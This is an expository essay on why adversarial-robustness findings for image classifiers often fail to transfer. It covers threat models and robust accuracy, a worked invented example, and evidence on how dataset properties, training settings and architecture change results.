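# Why robustness findings from narrow experiments often fail to transfer

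## What a robustness finding says and how far it reaches

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs change. Inputs can change by chance, as when a camera sensor adds noise or a hospital buys a different scanner, or because an attacker alters them to cause a mistake. More than 3,000 papers on deliberate attacks had appeared by the time *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers that withstand them.

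A robustness finding is a conclusion about how a system performs on altered inputs, or about which system or defence performs better on them. Like most findings in machine learning, it usually rests on few experimental settings. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, randomly sampled 103 machine-learning papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that more than 65% used three or fewer datasets for evaluation. People who build or regulate systems need a finding to hold in untested settings, and often it doesn't. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give the example of a model that, during development, diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists. In a field study in Thailand, poor lighting prevented it from grading many of the images.

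Their definition of robustness has four parts: a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. The target (here, the model's accuracy) is robust to the modifier (here, the input) if changes to the modifier within the stated domain move the target by no more than the stated tolerance. Without the domain and the tolerance, nobody can check the claim. The definition also applies to the finding itself. The finding is then the target, the experimental setting is the modifier, and the question is how far the setting can change before the finding changes.

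### The parts of a robustness experiment

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. A dataset is a collection of inputs, each paired with its correct label $y$. Developers fit the classifier on one part of the dataset, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. Researchers in the field often use two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 of the pictures set aside for testing. The standard version of ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

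An attack changes an input $x$ to $x+\delta$. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier returns any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it returns the wrong label the attacker chose. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so with the same permitted changes, the best targeted attack can't succeed more often than the best untargeted attack.

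A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses much the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks: goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker who may swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog will always win, however good the defence is.

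The threat model therefore needs a limit on the size of $\delta$, called the perturbation budget, and a way to measure size. Suppose an input consists of the three numbers (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and an attacker turns it into (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The change is (0, 0.3, −0.4). Three measures are common:

- ℓ0 counts the numbers that changed: 2.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the change: √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
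- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.4.

RobustBench allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so each colour value can move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Its ℓ2 budget for the same dataset is 0.5, which permits a different set of images.

Write $\Delta$ for the set of all changes within the budget. For a test set of $n$ inputs, robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\Delta}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

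The term in brackets equals 1 when the classifier returns the correct label and 0 when it doesn't. Because the formula takes the minimum over $\Delta$, an input contributes 0 if even one change in $\Delta$ leads to a wrong label. If $\Delta$ contains only the zero change, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search for a harmful $\delta$, and report the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. The search can miss a harmful $\delta$, so the reported share is an upper bound on the value in the formula. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2021 had an accuracy of 92.23% on unaltered images and 66.56% after attack. With accidental changes, no adversary is looking for the worst case, so Croce and colleagues instead average accuracy over several types and strengths of image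 corruption.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail. The developer attacks the current version of the network, adjusts its parameters so that it labels the altered images correctly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Freiesleben and Grote review such defences and judge them only partly successful, because they tend to work against certain attacks but not others and may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

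### An invented result

Consider a made-up finding: "defence D raises robust accuracy from 40% to 50%." The experimenters had to settle a good deal that this sentence leaves out. Suppose they kept the following fixed:

- The dataset was CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, its labels and its low resolution.
- Both classifiers had the same architecture and the same size.
- Training used one learning rate, one stopping point, one random seed and no extra images. (Extra data gives a clear advantage in both ordinary and robust accuracy, which is why RobustBench marks the entries that use it.)
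- The 40% came from plain adversarial training, and someone decided how much effort to spend on tuning it.
- The threat model was an untargeted attacker with full knowledge of the network and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
- The attack procedure was one search algorithm with a set number of steps and restarts.
- The metric was robust accuracy, in which all mistakes count the same.
- The images went straight from a file into the network. The platform had no camera, no compression and no second filter, and the operating context had no users and no passage of time.

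The ten-point difference applies to the single condition defined by everything in this list. Changing any item could change either percentage, or both by different amounts.

### Four kinds of claim

People draw at least four different claims from a result like this. The first is a level, such as 50% robust accuracy for a classifier trained with D. The second is a ranking, such as D beating plain adversarial training. The third is the effect of the defence, such as D adding ten points. The fourth is an explanation, for instance that D works because it stops the network from relying on faint patterns that no person would notice. Suppose later experiments repeat the comparison under three new conditions, again with invented numbers.

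| Condition | Without D | With D | Level of 50% holds | D still ranks first | Gain of ten points holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40% | 50% | yes | yes | yes |
| Second dataset | 20% | 30% | no | yes | yes |
| Larger network | 48% | 50% | yes | yes | no |
| Different attack | 35% | 31% | no | no | no |

In a new setting, a method's performance can drop sharply while its improvement over the baseline stays the same, or the improvement can disappear while performance holds steady. If there is an improvement, the method ranks above the baseline, but the ranking alone doesn't show how large the improvement is.

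Each claim also needs its own evidence before anyone extends it. A level is a property of a particular trained model. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, separates claims about a learned model from claims about the algorithm that produced it. To extend the 50%, someone has to attack the same model on inputs from the new setting. A good score after retraining with D on new data is evidence about D, but little evidence about the old model.

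To show that a ranking holds under new conditions, experimenters need to test every competing system under each condition, though the absolute scores may change as long as the order stays the same. Liao and colleagues split this into two questions. One is whether a given algorithm that outperforms its baselines on one dataset also does so on another. The other is whether, across algorithms in general, progress on the first dataset goes with progress on the second. Defence D could fail to transfer between two datasets even if most other defences transfer well between them.

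The effect of a defence has an exact definition in causal inference. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change $a$ to a training recipe $\psi$ on an outcome $y$ as

$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi]$$

Here $a$ is the addition of D, $y$ is robust accuracy and $\varnothing$ means no change. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever random variation the recipe leaves open. The definition includes the recipe, so "the effect of D" is undefined until someone specifies the architecture, the data and the rest of the recipe. Extending the finding to a new recipe takes a pair of runs under that recipe, one with D and one without. Runs on small models can't replace all of these pairs. König and colleagues point out that experiments on small models alone cannot establish whether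 a result holds at a larger scale, and that someone has to check at that scale.

A weaker version of the effect claim is that D helps at all, which concerns only the sign of the effect. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) describes the usual tests of generalisation as tests of whether an effect's sign or size carries over. Both assume a numerical outcome, so the paper seeks methods that also handle rankings.

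Explanations are harder to establish, because experimenters have to vary the supposed cause by itself. Liao and colleagues describe a case from reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward. PPO outperformed its predecessor, TRPO, and people credited the new algorithm. But PPO's code also contained several small refinements, such as a different way of scaling rewards. When researchers added and removed these separately, they found that the refinements mattered more than the switch of algorithm. The explanation involving D and faint patterns would need the same kind of test. It resembles an account that Freiesleben and Grote call dominant in recent research, in which networks exploit any predictive pattern in the data, including patterns people can't perceive, and attackers then manipulate those patterns. If the explanation is right, it reaches further than the ten-point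 result, because it predicts that D should stop helping on data that lack such patterns.

### Internal and external validity

All four claims can be wrong even within the original experiment. Internal validity is the extent to which a conclusion is correct for the condition the experimenters tested, and external validity is the extent to which it holds under conditions they did not test. Definitions of internal validity vary slightly. Liao and colleagues count every flaw within a single benchmark, including a test set too small to separate two models. König and colleagues use the term only for whether the experimental change caused the observed difference, and treat sampling noise separately as statistical validity. They also add construct validity, which is whether the experimenters measured what they meant to study.

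A poorly tuned baseline is an obvious possible explanation for the ten-point gain in the invented result. If the experimenters spent weeks tuning D and an afternoon tuning plain adversarial training, the gain may come from the extra tuning. Something similar has happened in the field. In one of the studies that Liao and colleagues reviewed, a standard method with a well-chosen stopping point performed about as well as newer alternatives.

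The attack is a subtler problem. Both percentages are upper bounds, and they may be too high by different amounts, so subtracting 40 from 50 may not give the real gain. Some defences make the usual search algorithms fail without making the network any harder to fool. If D is one of these, the 40% may be close to the truth while the 50% is far too high, and the real gain could be zero or negative. I would rank this threat above the others for robustness work because it doesn't arise with ordinary accuracy, which is measured just by checking the test images.

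Test images that also appear in the training set inflate a model's measured performance, but they distort a comparison between two methods only if one benefits from the duplicates more than the other. In CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10, about 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set, and removing them lowered models' performance by as much as 14% in relative terms.

Fixing these flaws does not ensure that a finding will transfer. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) notes a possible trade-off, in which a laboratory study with compelling evidence may have external validity only for a very narrow range of contexts. Robustness experiments have the same trade-off. Holding the dataset, network and attack fixed lets the experimenters credit the gain to D with some confidence, but it also means they learn nothing about other datasets,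 networks and attacks.

### From a measurement to an inference

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with test scores, and their answer, validity theory, is a body of work on what one may conclude from them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a paper they revised in August 2026, adapt it to machine learning. Their starting point is a short formula:

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

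A measurement $M(F)$ on a set of models $F$ supports an inference $I$ only together with a set of assumptions $A$. The same measurement of 50% can support a modest conclusion with weak assumptions or a bold one with strong assumptions, but the bold conclusion is only as well supported as the assumption with the least evidence. A large inference can be broken into steps, three of which matter most here.

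The generalisation inference goes from the score on the test set to the expected score on fresh data of the same kind. It holds if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. The last condition is easy to check for the invented result. At 95% confidence, the sampling error on a score of 50% is about one percentage point either way with 10,000 test images and about three with 1,000, so it does not explain a gap of ten points, though it may well explain smaller gaps. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2017 contest to predict the life outcomes of American teenagers, in which resampling the test set changed the top-ranked model for school grades more than half the time.

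The extrapolation inference goes from one benchmark to others. It requires that performance stay similar across related datasets and learning problems, and that the score under one metric be informative about the score under another. The evidence often supports extrapolating the ranking of models more than their scores. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to a subtle distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later used on. These results concern ordinary accuracy on clean photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that small corruptions still cause sharp drops in performance, so the stable ranking is no evidence that D keeps its place under attack.

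The conceptualisation inference goes from benchmarks to the task people care about. For this inference to hold, the learning problem has to capture the essentials of the task, the data have to represent its classes, and the metric has to reflect success at it. This step depends more on argument than on further measurement. For D, the question is whether resistance to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 amounts to robustness. Croce and colleagues call resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient.

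These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a failed condition removes one reason to believe the conclusion without proving it false. The paper recommends defining the intended inference, specifying the conditions that would make it valid, gathering evidence for and against each condition, and then limiting the inference to what the evidence supports.

For D, the first step is to choose the intended inference. If the inference is that D adds about ten points of robust accuracy to image classifiers generally, it is an effect claim with a wide scope. The second step then requires the three generalisation conditions and, because the evaluation uses attacks, that the search came about equally close to the worst case for both models. It also requires similar gains on other datasets, architectures and threat models, and an argument that the chosen budget represents the alterations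 that matter.

At the third step, the evidence is limited. The test set is large enough, and a stronger attack, adapted to D, could settle whether the gain is real. But because the experimenters used only one random seed, we don't know how much the gain would vary if they trained both models again. There is also no evidence about other datasets, networks or budgets.

The fourth step narrows the claim to roughly the following. On images similar to CIFAR-10, with this network and training recipe, D adds about ten points against a fully informed attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, provided that the attack was adequate and the gain persists after retraining. Kapoor and colleagues would also have the experimenters name the contexts in which they do not expect the finding to hold. The procedure can then start again with new data. If a second study finds gains of nine, four and one points on three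 further datasets, there is more evidence that D helps, but not that it adds ten points everywhere.

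## How the dataset shapes the result

After several failed attempts to make neural networks classify attacked images correctly, researchers tried to detect such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten of these detectors on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits in which many pixels are almost pure black or white. The most effective detector on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10.

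That detector uses kernel density estimation, which measures how crowded the region around a point is. It compares an image's values in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that carry the label the network assigned to it, and flags the image if few of them lie nearby. On MNIST, it caught the images of an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about it could evade it only by increasing the average ℓ2 size of the change from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the alteration. On CIFAR-10, even an attacker who didn't know about the detector evaded it. In 80% of cases, the altered photograph scored as more typical than the original, so a detector that flags untypical images would tend to flag the originals instead.

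Carlini and Wagner found exactly why another of the ten detectors worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. This detector uses principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from most to least by how much they vary across the dataset. Altered digits put unusual weight on the last patterns. MNIST digits are centred in a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last 74 of the 784 patterns lie almost entirely on that border. The detector was picking up the slight changes that typical attacks made to the border pixels. CIFAR-10 photographs have no empty border, and the same analysis showed no detectable difference between original and altered images.

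A detector can do worse on MNIST than on another dataset. One method runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers disagree. Against an attacker unaware of it, this method caught 75% of altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore can't estimate a detector's performance on other datasets by subtracting a fixed amount from its MNIST result. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test on more than MNIST.

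Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, tested a detector that worked on both datasets, but much better on one. It smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the median of a 2×2 window, then runs the classifier on the original and smoothed images. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. Smoothing should barely affect an ordinary image but undo much of an attack, so a high score suggests an altered image.

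| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.995 | 0.871 |
| Chosen threshold | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Altered images caught | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary images flagged by mistake | 1.7% | 20.3% |
| Classifier's accuracy on ordinary images | 99.5% | 78.3% |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Xu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the detector's accuracy on half the images and measured performance on the other half.

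They attribute the gap to the weak CIFAR-10 classifier, whose predictions are unstable on many ordinary images. Suppose it gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, and smoothing changes them to 0.40 and 0.60. The score is 0.30 even though nobody attacked the image. A digit that goes from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.98 and 0.02 scores only 0.02. The threshold for CIFAR-10 therefore has to be much higher. Using the MNIST threshold instead would flag at least 20.3% of ordinary photographs, because a lower threshold can only flag more.

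The explanation is plausible, but the dataset and the classifier changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap a better classifier would close. The attacker also didn't try to evade the detector, so the results in both columns are probably too favourable.

### Why black and white pixels help

Adversarial training shows the same contrast. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), it gave about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images, so its robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on the test set than on the training set. This gap suggested a shortage of data, and Schmidt and colleagues calculated how many training examples robustness requires in two artificial data models.

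In the Gaussian model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$:

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_d)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a fixed pattern of length $\sqrt d$, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level, at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single training example is enough to classify new images with at least 99% accuracy. Against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ (above a very small size), a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough for the same accuracy. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing.

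A made-up case shows what the extra examples are for. In it, $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma=5$, so each pixel is mostly noise. The classifier multiplies one training example by its label and stores the result as $w$. To label a new image, it multiplies each pixel by the matching entry of $w$, adds the products and takes the sign of the total. For an image of class +1, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare.

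If the attacker moves each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$. When $w$ comes from one example, it contains all of that example's noise, so the sum is about 40,700 and the total falls by about 10,200. The classifier is then wrong about half the time. When $w$ is the average of ten examples, much of the noise cancels, so the sum is about 15,100 and the total falls by about 3,800. The total then stays more than six standard deviations above zero.

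The second model, the Bernoulli model, is designed to resemble MNIST. Every pixel is −1 or +1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability $1/2+\tau$, where $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. For robustness, classifiers that only compute a weighted sum still need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, apart from a logarithmic factor, when the ratio of the budget to $\tau$ is fixed. But if the classifier first rounds every pixel to −1 or +1, one example is enough for any budget below 1.

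Pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white. With a budget of 0.3, which is common for MNIST, an attacker can raise a pixel of 0.05 to 0.35 or lower a pixel of 0.93 to 0.63. Rounding at 0.5 returns 0 and 1, as it would have without the attack. The same holds for every pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8. In a photograph, many pixels lie in between. A pixel of 0.49 rounds to 0, but with the much smaller CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.03, an attacker can raise it to 0.52. That rounds to 1, so rounding turns a change of 0.03 into a change of 1.

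Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to real networks. On MNIST, it greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness, but on CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. Both results agree with the theory. Much of a defence's good MNIST score may therefore come from something like rounding, which helps little on photographs.

### The same pictures with different pixel values

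MNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ in subject, colour and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pixel values. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made several versions of each dataset that people would label the same way. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version, so there was no distribution shift between training and testing.

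For MNIST, they blurred each image with an averaging filter and kept the brighter of the original and the blurred value at every pixel, which puts grey edges around the digits. For CIFAR-10, they pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1 with the formula

$$\hat x=\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12$$

A saturation level of $p=2$ leaves the image unchanged. At $p=16$ a mid-grey pixel of 0.6 becomes about 0.91, and at $p=\infty$ every pixel is 0 or 1. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 on the MNIST versions and 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 versions.

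| Version | Ordinary accuracy after standard training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, 5×5 filter | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, 8×8 filter | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
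| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Between the original CIFAR-10 and level 16, ordinary accuracy fell by about two points and robust accuracy rose by 36. Beyond level 64, the images lose information and ordinary accuracy falls sharply. The adversarially trained networks lost somewhat more accuracy on unattacked images, dropping from 85.4% to 79.9% at level 16. At that level, attacks made them misclassify very few of the images they otherwise classified correctly.

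Ding and colleagues also show mathematically how robust accuracy can change while ordinary accuracy stays the same. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change each number by up to 8/255. If the class depends only on whether the first number exceeds 0.5, the attacker can cause errors only on images whose first number is within 8/255 of 0.5, about 6% of them. If the class depends on whether the sum of all the numbers exceeds 1,536, the attacker can move the sum by about 96, while its standard deviation is only 16. They prove that the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy then errs on at least 92% of attacked images. Yet both problems allow perfect ordinary accuracy, and a reversible rearrangement of the images turns one problem into the other.

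The CIFAR-10 experiments don't fully rule out that saturating the images only made harmful changes harder for the attack to find, not rarer. The evidence for MNIST is stronger because it comes from a training method that proves an upper limit on the error under any attack within the budget. That limit was 3.0% on MNIST rounded to 0 or 1 and 37.7% on the original. Part of the difference may come from a looser proof on the grey pixels, but the low error on the rounded digits can't be due to a weak attack.

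One dataset can also be harder to classify than another but easier to defend. Fashion-MNIST replaces MNIST's digits with small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Ding and colleagues made a second version that keeps only the outlines. Standard training reached 92.7% accuracy on the full pictures and 88.3% on the outlines, but robust accuracy after adversarial training was 65.3% on the full pictures and 86.6% on the outlines. Someone who chose the outlines because they are harder to classify than MNIST would therefore get a lenient test of robustness. Brightness mattered too. Changing the exposure of CIFAR-10 images barely affected ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy varied widely.

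### Which property of the data is responsible

Saturation moves pixels to the ends of the permitted range, where an attacker can push them in only one direction. Fully saturating CIFAR-10 reduces the volume of permitted changes by a factor of about 2 to the power of 2,990. Ding and colleagues tested whether this explains the robustness by letting the attacker move pixels beyond the range. Robust accuracy on the fully saturated images fell from 79.7% to 79.4%, so they rejected the explanation.

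Saturation also moves the classes further apart, which should force an attacker to make larger changes, and robust accuracy was higher on the versions with greater distance between classes. But robust accuracy still differed after Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and rounded MNIST until their class distances matched that of the version blurred with a 5×5 filter. It was 94.9% on the original, 98.5% on the rounded digits and 89.6% on the blurred ones. The thresholding account fits these numbers better, because after the reduction the rounded digits have only the pixel values 0.105 and 0.895, and a change of 0.3 still can't move either past 0.5.

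Distance between classes may still matter within a dataset. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) notes that in CIFAR-10 the cat class is much closer to dog, bird and deer than to automobile and truck, and suggests this as a reason adversarial training protects some classes better than others. Average robustness over all ten classes hides these differences, and it would change if the dataset had more vehicles and fewer animals. However, the evidence is hard to combine across studies. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 57 papers on data and robustness and found no standard way to measure the separation between classes.

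The sample-size explanation has held up better. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their parameters. It proves that, for Gaussian data, ordinary prediction needs one such example and robust prediction needs a number proportional to $\sqrt d$. The result agrees with Schmidt and colleagues and covers a newer kind of learner, but it applies to the same artificial type of data. The extra examples may not need labels, since *Robust Alignment* (2026) derives that roughly $\sqrt d$ additional unlabelled examples can close the gap in the Gaussian model.

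On real images, the benefit of more data depends on the dataset and on the examples added. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the MNIST versions stopped improving at about 27,000 training images, while on the CIFAR-10 versions it was still rising with the full training set. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

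Those differences are small, and the sampling error on each score is about one point. A second comparison by Lee and colleagues is more convincing. They trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images. With standard training, the two sets gave almost the same ordinary accuracy, 78.46% and 77.60%. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 39.56% on the easy set and 8.68% on the hard set, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. They explain that a network under attack can fit hard images only by memorising them, which doesn't help with new images. Schmidt and colleagues' result therefore still holds for examples drawn from one distribution, but the number of images in a dataset is a poor predictor of how robust a network trained on it can be.

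Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of dimension, the number of values in an input, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They reduced the same images to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on three tasks: recognising seeds, recognising food, and identifying which image generator produced a picture. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the average squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeed. From the smallest to the largest images, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the image generators.

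Larger images are more vulnerable under a limit per pixel but less vulnerable under a fixed ℓ2 budget. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the attacker spreads the change over many more values. The total ℓ2 length of the required change more than doubled for food and grew by about 30% for the image generators. The task also affected the ranking of networks. For food, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training was the most robust at every size. For the image generators, one architecture was the most robust at the two smallest sizes, another at 256×256 and a third at 400×400.

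An older theory predicts that high dimension makes such attacks unavoidable. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the space, so a small change can move a point into another class. The proofs assume that each class is spread widely over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated each class's volume and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows. With these estimates, the theory's lower bound on the attacker's success rate falls below zero and is therefore uninformative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that geometry probably does not explain practical attacks by itself. The experiments are evidence that image size has an effect, but not that this theory explains it. Resizing also removes detail that helps to tell classes apart.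 Xiong and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, because most studies examine one property of the data at a time although the properties tend to change together.

The explanation based on faint predictive patterns, which section one applied to defence D, also puts the cause in the data. If it were complete, a network trained on images without those patterns should be robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated a test of this kind with a version of CIFAR-10 designed to keep only the patterns that survive attack. Standard training on it gave some robustness, but at a budget of 8/255 robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The paper argues that some attacks succeed because of irregularities in the network's learned boundary, without exploiting any pattern in the data.

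## How the classifier and its training shape the result

If some attacks exploit irregularities in a network's learned boundary, results should also depend on how developers build and train the network. They choose an architecture, the layout of the network's layers. Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, or transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate every patch to every other. Developers also choose the number of parameters, the pre-training (an earlier round of training on a large general dataset) and many settings for the training run itself.

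Suppose that defence D, the invented defence from section one, competes with a second invented defence, E, on three classifiers.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy with D | Robust accuracy with E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 46% | 43% |
| Large convolutional network | 50% | 51% |
| Large transformer | 48% | 54% |

D would beat E by three points in an experiment on the small network alone, but E would beat D by six in one on the transformer. Each result would be correct for the classifier tested. E is better on average over the three rows, but a team that can only run the small network should still choose D. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another.

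### Settings that can outweigh the defence

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings used in 21 published versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Training lasted from 30 to 300 passes through the data, and the versions used three different values of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step, which discourages the network from fitting quirks of the training images.

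Two of the methods show what this can do to a comparison. Standard adversarial training penalises the network for wrong predictions on the altered image $x'$. TRADES, a popular alternative, uses the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the probabilities change under attack, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture with both methods and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at a budget of 8/255.

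| Weight decay | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES leads in both rows. But its original code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while a later implementation of standard adversarial training used 0.0005. At those values, standard adversarial training leads by 52.19% to 50.94%. I wouldn't rely on that lead, because it is hardly larger than the sampling error of about one point on each score. But standard adversarial training gains 3.5 points from the change in weight decay alone, which is harder to dismiss, and many papers propose new defences based on smaller gains.

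Tuning on unaltered images would not reveal the problem. When Pang and colleagues lowered weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001, accuracy under a simpler ten-step attack fell from 56.60% to 49.45%, but ordinary accuracy only fell from 86.07% to 85.87%. They also tried two forms of adversarial training that need less compute. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also helped with these methods, but by only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

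The same training setting can also help against one attacker and hurt against another. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lowering it improved robustness by up to 64% against transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares altered images on a substitute model. Raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against query attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs to the real model and observes the outputs. They attribute both results to smoothness. A low learning rate tends to produce a network whose outputs vary less smoothly with the input, so images prepared on a smoother substitute often fail on it, but an attacker who can query that network needs only a small change to fool it. The best learning rate for robustness therefore depends on the type of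 attack.

### Architecture, size and pre-training

Several earlier benchmarks gave every classifier the same settings, which favours the classifiers those settings suit. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes a study that tuned each configuration separately. The study fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks, each with 5 to 90 million parameters, by continuing their training on a smaller dataset for a specific task. The six datasets contain general objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images of land use. The study fine-tuned each network using two penalties (standard adversarial training and TRADES) and three protocols: updating all parameters for 50 passes through the data, updating all of them for five, or updating only the last layer for 50.

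That makes 1,440 configurations, all fine-tuned against the same kind of attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The study then measured the accuracy of each under five conditions: unaltered images, attacks limited by ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes), and common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. This gave 7,200 measurements.

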